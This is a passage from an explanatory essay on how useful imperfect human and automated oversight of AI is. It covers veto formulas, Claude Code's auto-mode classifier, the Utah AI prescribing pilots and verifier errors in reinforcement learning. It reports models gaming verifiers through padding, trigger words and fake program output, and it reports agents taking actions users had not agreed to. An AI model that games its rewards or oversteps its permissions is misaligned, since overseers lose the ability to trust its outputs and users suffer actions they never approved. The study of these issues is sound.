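Most overseers judge a long stream of actions, so an organisation also has to decide whether their veto is worth having. Let *a* be the share of the AI's actions that are better than the overseer's alternative, *f* the share of those good actions that the overseer overrides, and *d* the share of the bad ones that the overseer catches. Per action, the veto saves (1 − *a*)*dH* on average and loses *afL*, so its value is

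(1 − *a*)*dH* − *afL*.

If the two mistakes cost the same, this is just correct overrides minus wrong corrections, as in the earlier examples.

Suppose 10 of an AI's 1,000 actions are bad. An overseer who catches 80 percent of the bad ones fixes eight. If *H* = *L*, the veto does more harm than good once the overseer overrides more than eight of the 990 good actions, or about 0.8 percent. The table shows the largest share of good actions that an overseer with *d* = 0.8 can override before the veto does more harm than good.

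| Share of AI's actions that are good (*a*) | *H* = *L* | *H* = 10*L* | *H* = 100*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.9% | 89% | No limit |
| 95% | 4.2% | 42% | No limit |
| 99% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 81% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8.0% |

If *H* = *L*, an overseer who overrides 2 percent of good actions improves results with an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, but the same overseer worsens them with an AI that is right 99 percent of the time. The more often the AI is right, the fewer wrong corrections an overseer can make before doing more harm than good. But if the AI's rare errors are disasters, each doing 100 times as much harm as a wrong correction, the same overseer is worth having even when the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time.

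The 81 percent in the table is a break-even point, not a standard to aim for. An overseer who blocks 81 percent of good actions and 80 percent of bad ones can't tell them apart. Vetoes like these break even only because this AI is hardly worth using. One action in 100 goes wrong, and the damage cancels what the other 99 gain over the overseer's own choices. An overseer who still blocked 80 percent of bad actions but only 2 percent of good ones would save about 0.78*L* per action.

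People usually don't know *H* for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. An overseer can defend almost any number of wrong corrections by imagining a bad enough outcome, so an organisation should examine its guess about *H* as closely as its AI's error rate. It can also avoid using one average *H* for every action. Mistakenly editing a draft and mistakenly deleting the only copy have very different values of *H*, so there is no reason to apply the same threshold to both.

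The veto formula can also be derived from signal detection theory. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give a formula that adds up the values of correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, each multiplied by how often it occurs. Subtracting the value of never stepping in from this total gives the veto formula. In signal detection theory, a lower intervention threshold raises both *d* and *f*.

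Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments don't easily adjust their threshold when the payoffs change. An overseer who moves from low-stakes to high-stakes work may therefore keep the old threshold. Giving the veto only to people who are good at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs would help, but they can be as hard to identify as the better bail judges were.

### When the overseer can pause and ask

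Overseers can often hold an action while they find out more. Pauker and Kassirer analysed the medical version of this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where a doctor can order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above a higher one, and test and act on the result if it is in between.

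For an overseer, suppose that asking a question costs *c* in time and trouble and always reveals whether the action is bad. Letting the action through costs *pH* on average, stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking costs *c*. Asking is the cheapest of the three when

*c*/*H* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

If *L* = 10, *H* = 100 and *c* = 1, an overseer who can't ask should veto any action with more than a 9 percent chance of being bad. An overseer who can ask should do so when the chance is between 1 and 90 percent, and veto without asking above that. The overseer who can ask interrupts more often but makes far fewer wrong corrections, because an action with a 30 percent chance of being bad now leads to a question instead of a veto.

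Real answers are less reliable. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how a test's accuracy shifts both thresholds. If the answer correctly flags 90 percent of bad actions but wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones, the range in which the overseer above should ask shrinks to between about 2 and 42 percent. The Waymo car in Austin stopped and asked, then drove past the bus because it got a wrong answer.

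Asking early makes the most sense where someone can easily dismiss a false alarm. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professional annotators marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. Some worked without AI, some with an AI that marked only faces it detected with high confidence, and some with an AI that also marked doubtful ones. The last group finished sooner than the others and missed fewer faces. An annotator could delete a false face from a whole stretch of video with two clicks, but adding a missing one might mean adjusting a box over many frames.

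### Automatic approval of a coding agent's actions

Anthropic uses similar reasoning in Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, and over time many stopped looking closely, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, makes most of these decisions instead.

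Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons more carefully, but only about the actions the first one flagged.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
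|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The figures for wrong blocks come from 10,000 actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's employees, but those for misses come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

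The second stage lowers the rate of wrong blocks by 8.1 percentage points and raises the rate of misses by 10.4 points. By the veto formula, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth adding unless a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrong block. Losing a company's main database could easily do more harm than that. It makes sense to be stricter about the worst actions, as Anthropic is for some of them. It designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

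A wrong block usually costs little. The agent receives the reason for it and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code turns to a person. This matters because long tasks give the classifier many chances to be wrong. At 0.4 percent, and assuming that errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 100 harmless actions is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

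If each wrong block ended the session, a third of such tasks would fail for no good reason. This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that wrong blocks are independent. If the classifier wrongly blocks one action in a session, it may wrongly block others in the same session, which would leave more sessions with no wrong blocks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Asking the user would settle most such cases, because the missing fact is what the user wants. Asking the agent would be less safe, because it could argue the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier for this reason.

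*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. The testers stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

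| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. On this evidence, having a person approve every action adds almost nothing to the safety of auto mode.

But the study measured only *d*. A reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic gives no rate of wrong blocks for this test. The 0.4 percent figure comes from the company's earlier evaluation, which used different data. People protecting their own work might also look harder than the testers, who had no projects of their own at stake.

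Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but has similar weaknesses. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 percent of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users had not been randomly assigned to the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agents work longer without interruption.

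People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans. People may therefore use their time better by reviewing the agent's plans than by checking each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

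An overseer who has to estimate *p*, *H* and *L* in the middle of a task will often get them wrong. Some organisations therefore decide beforehand who will have the final say, and in which situations.

Under a 12-month agreement, Utah lets the company Doctronic test an AI that renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic Final Agreement*, 2026). In the first phase, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the AI proves consistently safe, doctors will instead review renewals soon after the AI issues them (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). A newer pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne treatments, takes the same approach, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial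 prescriptions*, 2026).

This loosely follows the veto formula. At the start, nobody knows *a*, so the state reviews every renewal. As good results accumulate, the likely share of bad renewals falls, and so does the value of checking each renewal. The state then has to decide how many good results are enough to justify reviewing fewer.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for Doctronic's first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, if an overseer catches 80 percent of errors, reviewing every renewal would be worthwhile if a serious error cost more than about 100 times as much as a review. After 1,250 renewals with no serious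 error, the upper limit would be about 0.24 percent, and an error would have to cost more than about 520 times as much as a review to justify checking every renewal.

The AI can renew 192 drugs, so 250 patients in total would average little more than one per drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes a stricter rule, in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then a random sample of about 10 percent. This protects much better against an AI that handles most drugs well but one class badly.

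About three months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic graded the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Those cases are the most useful part of the record, because they could show how often the doctor was wrong as well as how often the AI was. The grades would be more convincing if they came from independent graders who didn't know which decisions were the AI's and which were the doctors'. A wrong refusal can also harm patients, who may run out of a drug they need.

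Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to shut the pilot down (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). The campaign group Public Citizen objected to the loosening itself, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Random sampling can still detect a rise in errors, but only after some patients have received bad prescriptions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad renewal can do before somebody notices. This is one reason to exclude controlled drugs, as the pilot does.

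Aviation adopted a fixed rule after a mid-air collision. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the two crews opposite commands. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who could not see those commands, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's system commanded a climb and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Boeing's crew obeyed their system, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

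International guidance had not been clear enough about which instruction took priority. Afterwards, the International Civil Aviation Organization specified that pilots should follow the automated command even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Here a wrong correction can kill as many people as a missed error, so *L* is about as large as *H* and the threshold is around 50 percent. A controller who can't see what the two systems have commanded will rarely have good reason to be that sure they are wrong, and has no time to ask. The systems also coordinate their commands, so one crew following its command protects nobody if the other crew doesn't. A fixed rule lets each crew predict what the other will do.

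Prescription renewals have none of these features. A doctor can usually wait an hour and phone the patient, and one doctor's override doesn't make another patient's renewal more dangerous. So a rule that changes with the evidence suits renewals better.

A third way to set the threshold is to divide cases by the AI's confidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the best policy let the AI decide cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also tried less hard when the AI was confident. Showing them the predictions added almost nothing beyond the benefit of dividing the cases.

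McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, found something similar in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Their model assigns separate penalties to rejecting a good applicant and hiring a bad one. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure. People who received its recommendations did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone.

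If overseers step in only when the AI's confidence is low, they will miss cases where it is confidently wrong. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent just as it made its worst mistake, so this rule would have kept the overseer from stepping in. Randomly checking some high-confidence cases would at least show how often this happens.

### Why attention costs more as AI improves

The veto formula assumes *d* is fixed, but people get worse at catching errors when they rarely see them. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

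Psychologists call this kind of decline the vigilance decrement. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, note that it can come from a poorer ability to tell good from bad, which also produces more false alarms, or from a higher threshold for intervening, which produces fewer. Anthropic's results can't show which happened, because they include only the catches and not the false alarms. Some rise in the threshold would be reasonable, since 50 harmless requests in a row are evidence that the next will be harmless. It becomes a mistake when the damage one dangerous command could do outweighs the time and effort of reviewing every request.

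An employer might try paying reviewers to stay alert. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have studied why this gets more expensive as AI improves. People must put in effort to review outputs that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them alert rises sharply, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. A company may then reasonably delay using the better AI, run it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable one that keeps its staff alert.

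A simple model shows where the cost comes from. An employer pays a reviewer *R* for each correct output. The AI errs with probability *p*. A reviewer who makes effort *e*, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches a share *e* of the errors, and the effort costs them *e*²/2. Effort raises their expected pay by *Rpe*, so they do best by choosing *e* = *Rp*. To get them to catch 80 percent of errors, the employer must pay:

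| AI's error rate | Pay per correct output | Cost of the effort to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.32 |

Nearly all the money rewards the reviewer for outputs that the AI got right anyway. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem extends beyond this example. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of sustaining any level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. Better-designed bonuses can slow this growth, but no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it. Their model rules out fines and assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Doctors and pilots have other reasons to be careful, so the theorem describes a pressure on overseers but doesn't predict that all of them will stop checking the AI's work.

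Overseers may also lose the skill that makes their attention useful. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from the AI's failures on cases they work through themselves and forget on the rest. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share of cases equal to

γ/(φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work through half the cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. The exact numbers depend on rates that are hard to measure. The problem shrinks if people also learn from checking correct answers, but it disappears only if those teach as much as failures do.

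Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for the reviewer to catch. If the employer secretly inserts an error into 5 percent of tasks and pays a bonus of 16 for each one caught, the reviewer in the example again chooses *e* = 0.8, no matter how rarely the AI fails. The bonuses cost about 0.64 per task, compared with about 80 under the original scheme when the AI errs 1 percent of the time. The planted errors have to look like real ones, and the employer must make sure none takes effect.

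The model assumes that a reviewer can fix the AI's errors but never spoils a correct output. If reviewers can only approve or reject, and earn a bonus for each planted error they catch, they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. Even an honest reviewer would have reason to become too suspicious, because they would see errors in about 6 percent of tasks instead of 1 percent. An employer could counter this by also planting unusual actions that are known to be sound and paying reviewers for approving them.

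Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that overseers can also save attention by choosing an AI with predictable weaknesses. A person overseeing KataGo can ignore nearly every move and watch for rings in danger. If the same number of errors occurred at random, that person would have to check every move and would probably overrule many good ones.

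## What does a language model learn when right answers are marked wrong?

A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI makes one patient's treatment worse, but a wrong correction used to train a model also changes how the model answers later questions. In training, the overseer is often a verifier, because even a small academic experiment can produce nearly half a million answers to mark.

### How a mark changes the model

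Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier marks each one 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The training program compares each mark with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average marks become more likely and answers with below-average marks become less likely. In a common version of the method, the direction and strength of the push for each answer is

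push = (mark − group average) / standard deviation of the group's marks.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right twice.

| Answer | Push with correct marking | Push if the verifier rejects the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.73 |
| Right | +1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

With correct marking, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. After the wrong rejection, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Training now pushes the model away from the rejected right answer as hard as from the wrong ones, and pushes it harder than before towards the accepted right answer. If the accepted answer used a textbook method and the rejected one an unusual method, the model learns to prefer the textbook method, although both worked.

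The model still improves on balance, since the pushes on the two right answers add up to +1.15, compared with +2 under correct marking. But if the verifier rejects both right answers, all four marks are 0, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

### When do errors only slow learning down?

Let *f* be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects and *d* the share of wrong answers that it catches, as in the veto formula. Its two error rates are then *f* and 1 − *d*. Subtracting both from 1 gives

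*J* = 1 − *f* − (1 − *d*) = *d* − *f*.

On average, a verifier marks right answers higher than wrong ones by *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rejects right answers as often as wrong ones, since its marks then carry no information about which answers are right.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for training when the errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *η* the speed of learning and *σ* the standard deviation of the marks, then

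rate of change of *p* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)².

When *J* is above zero, the wrong answers gradually disappear, and marking errors delay learning without changing the final result. When *J* is zero, the model drifts without improving, and when it is below zero, the wrong answers take over.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while flipping some of the marks at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training runs end, so slower learning can leave the model worse. Gupta and Joshi report that with a *J* of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were right answers marked wrong and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right. With clean marks, it scored 20.8.

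The formula may explain why wrong acceptances do more harm here than wrong rejections. Learning slows when *σ* is large, and while most answers are wrong, wrong acceptances cause most of the variation in the marks. A model that scores about 20 is still wrong most of the time. Wrong rejections would matter more late in training, when most answers are right.

Some models can learn despite many random marking errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the marks on 40 percent of the questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5 to 72 percent, and correct marks would have raised it to 76. But Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when the researchers flipped 30 percent of the marks, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow progress at that value. *J* is therefore a useful first check on a verifier, but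 a positive *J* doesn't guarantee that training will work.

The theory by Rad and colleagues also implies that, even with perfect marking, training eventually concentrates on whichever kind of right answer the model gave most often at the start. If the model uses one sound method 50 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, the first will tend to replace the second. A verifier that rejects the rarer method speeds this up. Training of this sort also can't reinforce a method that the model never tries.

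### How often do verifiers reject right answers?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a language model answer about 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected. Two other language models then marked those answers again. Both judged 87,000 of them (38.5 percent) to be right, and Xu and colleagues counted these as wrong rejections. They checked 200 of these by hand and found only one wrong answer.

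Most of the rejected right answers differed from the answer key only in form. Often the answer or the key contained ordinary words. Others were missing a space, or gave an interval where the key had inequalities.

The 38.5 percent is a share of the verifier's rejections, not of all right answers. The model wrote about a million answers. If every answer the verifier didn't reject was right, it rejected about 10 percent of the right answers. That share would be somewhat higher if some of the answers it didn't reject were wrong or unusable.

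The share of rejections that are mistaken also depends heavily on how good the model is. If a verifier rejected 10 percent of right answers and every wrong one, and the model were right 99 times in 100, about 91 percent of the rejections would be mistaken, because there would be so few wrong answers to reject. As a model improves, right answers should therefore make up a growing share of a fixed verifier's rejections.

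On a set of harder questions that Xu and colleagues used for training, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20 percent of the model's answers on average. Early in training, it marked every answer wrong on half of the questions. These included about 15 percent of all the questions, on which the model had given at least one right answer. Credit would probably have helped most on that 15 percent, because the model most needs to repeat its rare successes on hard problems.

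Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied language models that judge answers without the answer key a rule-based verifier has. They sorted problems into four equal groups by difficulty and looked at how GPT-4o judged 5,000 correct answers from each group. According to Gupta and Joshi, GPT-4o rejected 49.0 percent of the correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6 percent in the easiest.

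GPT-4o often worked out its own solution and compared it with the given answer. When its solution was wrong, it rejected the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own solution was wrong in 39.1 percent of the wrong rejections on hard problems. An expert can similarly mistake a stronger player's good move for a blunder.

On some hard multiple-choice problems, verifiers did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every right answer, so *f* is 1. It accepts a wrong answer when the model picks that same option, so if the model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, *d* is 0.5 and *J* is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on these verdicts, but by the theory above, doing so would teach it the verifier's mistake.

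GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would easily solve many of these problems. But the difficulty remains on problems the newer verifier can't solve, and those may be the ones on which developers hope the model in training will surpass it.

### What models learn from consistent errors

A model can learn to avoid a marking error if it always affects the same kind of answer, but not if it occurs at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts at each. Both models initially got about 20 percent right and reached about 90 percent when trained with an error-free verifier.

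| Planted error | What happened to the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Rose later, but to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in English | Rose later still |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed to almost zero |

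When the verifier rejected a format that the model often used, the model first dropped the format and then learned arithmetic as usual. The penalty for English was much harsher because nearly every right answer was in English at the start and received no reward. One of the two models, from the Qwen family, still learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. The other, OLMo, padded its answers with repeated English words, and the language-detection software failed to recognize them as English.

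OLMo's trick is worrying because wrongly rejecting honest answers had taught the model to game the verifier. The Qwen model's recovery looks complete only because Egashira and colleagues scored whether the sums were right. A user who can't read Chinese would not consider the recovery complete.

Both models could escape the penalty because the same sum can be written in many ways. If an overseer dislikes an unfamiliar method, rewording won't help, and the model could recover its score only by giving up the method. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this case, but by the same logic, a model could end up with normal accuracy but fewer ways of solving problems, and measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss. They point out that if a verifier rejected every answer in some domain, the model would learn nothing there because every answer would get the same mark.

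Even when a model can find another format, the delay may hurt its performance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based verifier rejected right answers in certain formats. The model scored 20.4 with the faulty marks and 31.2 when the training program estimated the rate of wrong rejections and allowed for it. The program needed to send only about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier to estimate that rate.

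Accepting wrong answers did far more damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Soon nearly every answer earned full marks, right or wrong, so the marks could do little to improve the model further. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a computer program and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under correct marking.

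A model can avoid wrong rejections and still answer correctly, as Qwen did by answering in Chinese, but it can also be rewarded for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The overall error rate may therefore be a poor measure of the danger. A verifier that accepted slightly wrong answers on only one side of the true value did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it made fewer errors at the start. The one-sided verifier seems to have taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

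The models were small and did arithmetic, and researchers had planted the errors. Still, the results are a good reason not to fix wrong rejections by making a verifier more lenient overall.

### Repairing wrong rejections

Xu and colleagues tried a more limited repair. They trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rule-based verifier had rejected. The rechecking made training take about 6 percent longer. They then trained two models with and without TinyV and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems.

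| | Rule-based verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of all four tests | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, problems with hard-to-mark answers | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of all four tests | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, problems with hard-to-mark answers | 62.7% | 69.1% |

The average gains are just under three points, and much of that comes from the problems with hard-to-mark answers. On the other three tests together, Qwen2.5-7B gained only about 0.2 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 1.6. The true gains there could be larger, because Xu and colleagues marked those tests with the original rule-based verifier, which may have kept rejecting right answers in unusual forms. But they also chose training questions known to produce wrong rejections, so training on an ordinary set would probably produce smaller gains.

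They also didn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi note. This rate matters because language models tend to mark leniently. On one mathematics test, a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.5. The rule-based checker described earlier accepted no wrong answers on the same test and had a *J* of about 0.9. In another experiment, phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning could sway a language model acting as judge. The model being trained learned to exploit this, and 94 percent of its outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

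TinyV's design limits this risk but doesn't remove it. Because TinyV checks every rejected answer, a model in training could still learn to produce wrong answers that TinyV accepts. Reviewing a random sample of TinyV's acceptances by hand would show whether that was happening.

### When human raters prefer the familiar

Jokes, stories and advice have no answer key, so developers often ask people to rate or compare answers, then train the model to produce what those people would prefer. If raters favour familiar writing, they will mark down unfamiliar writing that is just as good.

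Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness. To measure how typical each answer was, they used a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, and calculated how probable it found the wording. They then fitted the formula

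rating = true quality + *α* × log-probability + noise,

where a positive *α* means that raters prefer typical text. They got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. On the usual model of how people choose between two options, this means that if two answers are equally good but the words of one are on average twice as predictable, people will prefer the predictable one about 60 percent of the time.

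Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. The more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater would be right to reward that. Some of the measured preference may therefore reflect those differences.

A mild preference can have a large effect on the model because training amplifies it. Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally good answers, a fully trained model gives each one a probability proportional to

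(its probability under the base model)^*γ*, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*,

where *β* is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the base model would write three equally good stories 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If *γ* is 5, the trained model will write them about 92, 7 and 1 percent of the time. Raters never had to call the third story bad. They only had to like it slightly less.

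Trained models may also repeat themselves for reasons other than raters' taste. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of models through each stage of training and measured how predictable their short stories were to a base model from the other family. The stories became 7 to 9 percent less surprising in one family and about 24 percent less in the other. Nearly all of the change came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they had learned from anyone's preferences. The preference stage did add to the narrowing when measured by how familiar the stories were to the family's own final model.

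Example stories can also pass on specific habits. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite a study that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. They also cite work concluding, contrary to Nik Khah and Bahreini, that imitation preserves variety and preference training destroys it. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the fixed layout of a chat by itself makes a model's answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that after training on examples, some models' writing is too varied. Raters' taste plausibly contributes to the sameness, but nobody has established how much.

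Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that a model trained on such preferences picks up the raters' taste and passes it on when it marks other models' work. When they asked models which of two stories was better, training raised the preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, although the data can't rule out a rise of about five points for the most different pairs. Training did make the models' choices depend more on a story's length and on which story came first.

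Users may still be able to get the unfamiliar answers by asking differently. Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes instead of one. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Asking for the probabilities may not help much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking only for many answers worked about as well. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93 percent of the possibilities with a plain request and 87 percent when it also had to state probabilities.

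Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a related method on the names of characters, using 20 models and almost 45,000 stories. Their program has the model write a story with blanks for the names, then generate several sets of names with probabilities. The program favours names that it hasn't used much before. The chance that two characters picked at random share a name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. Giving the models a list of banned names worked much less well. They stopped using those names but began to overuse others, and more often made up names that no real person has.

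## Can a learner surpass the overseer who corrects it?

A verifier marks a model's finished answer. An overseer can also take over partway through a task, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. The learner then trains on the record of what both of them did. Taking over prevents many accidents, but if the overseer does so whenever the learner tries something unfamiliar, the learner never finds out whether it would have worked and may end up no better than the overseer.

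In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) looked for a way around this in simulated driving. The teacher is a driving program that no longer changes, and the learner is a program that improves with practice. At each step both propose an action, and a fixed rule decides which one the car takes.

### Two rules for taking over

A strict rule compares the actions themselves. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that the learner would choose action *a* in the current situation. The teacher takes over when

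average of log *P*(*a*) < *ε*,

where the average is over the actions the teacher might choose and *ε* is a fixed threshold. In other words, the teacher takes over when the learner is too unlikely to do what the teacher would do.

A more tolerant rule compares expected results. Let *Q*(*a*) be the expected total reward if the car takes action *a* and the teacher drives from then on, and let *V* be the expected total if the teacher chooses the first action too. The teacher takes over only when

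*V* − average of *Q*(*a*) > *ε*,

with the average now over the actions the learner might choose. The learner can do something quite different from the teacher, as long as the teacher's own choice isn't expected to do better by more than the margin *ε*.

Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow one. The learner would overtake, but the teacher would stay behind. Under the strict rule, the teacher takes over every time the learner tries to pull out, so the learner never overtakes and never gets the reward for it. The tolerant rule lets the learner pull out if the expected result is good enough.

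The rules also lead to different guarantees about how well the pair drives during training. Let *J* be expected total reward, with each step's reward counting *γ* times as much as the reward one step earlier. Let *R* be the largest possible reward for a single step and *H* the entropy of the teacher's choices, a measure of how much they vary. Under the strict rule,

*J*(teacher) − *B* ≤ *J*(pair) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *B*, with *B* = √2 *R* √(*H* − *ε*) / (1 − *γ*)².

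Under the tolerant rule,

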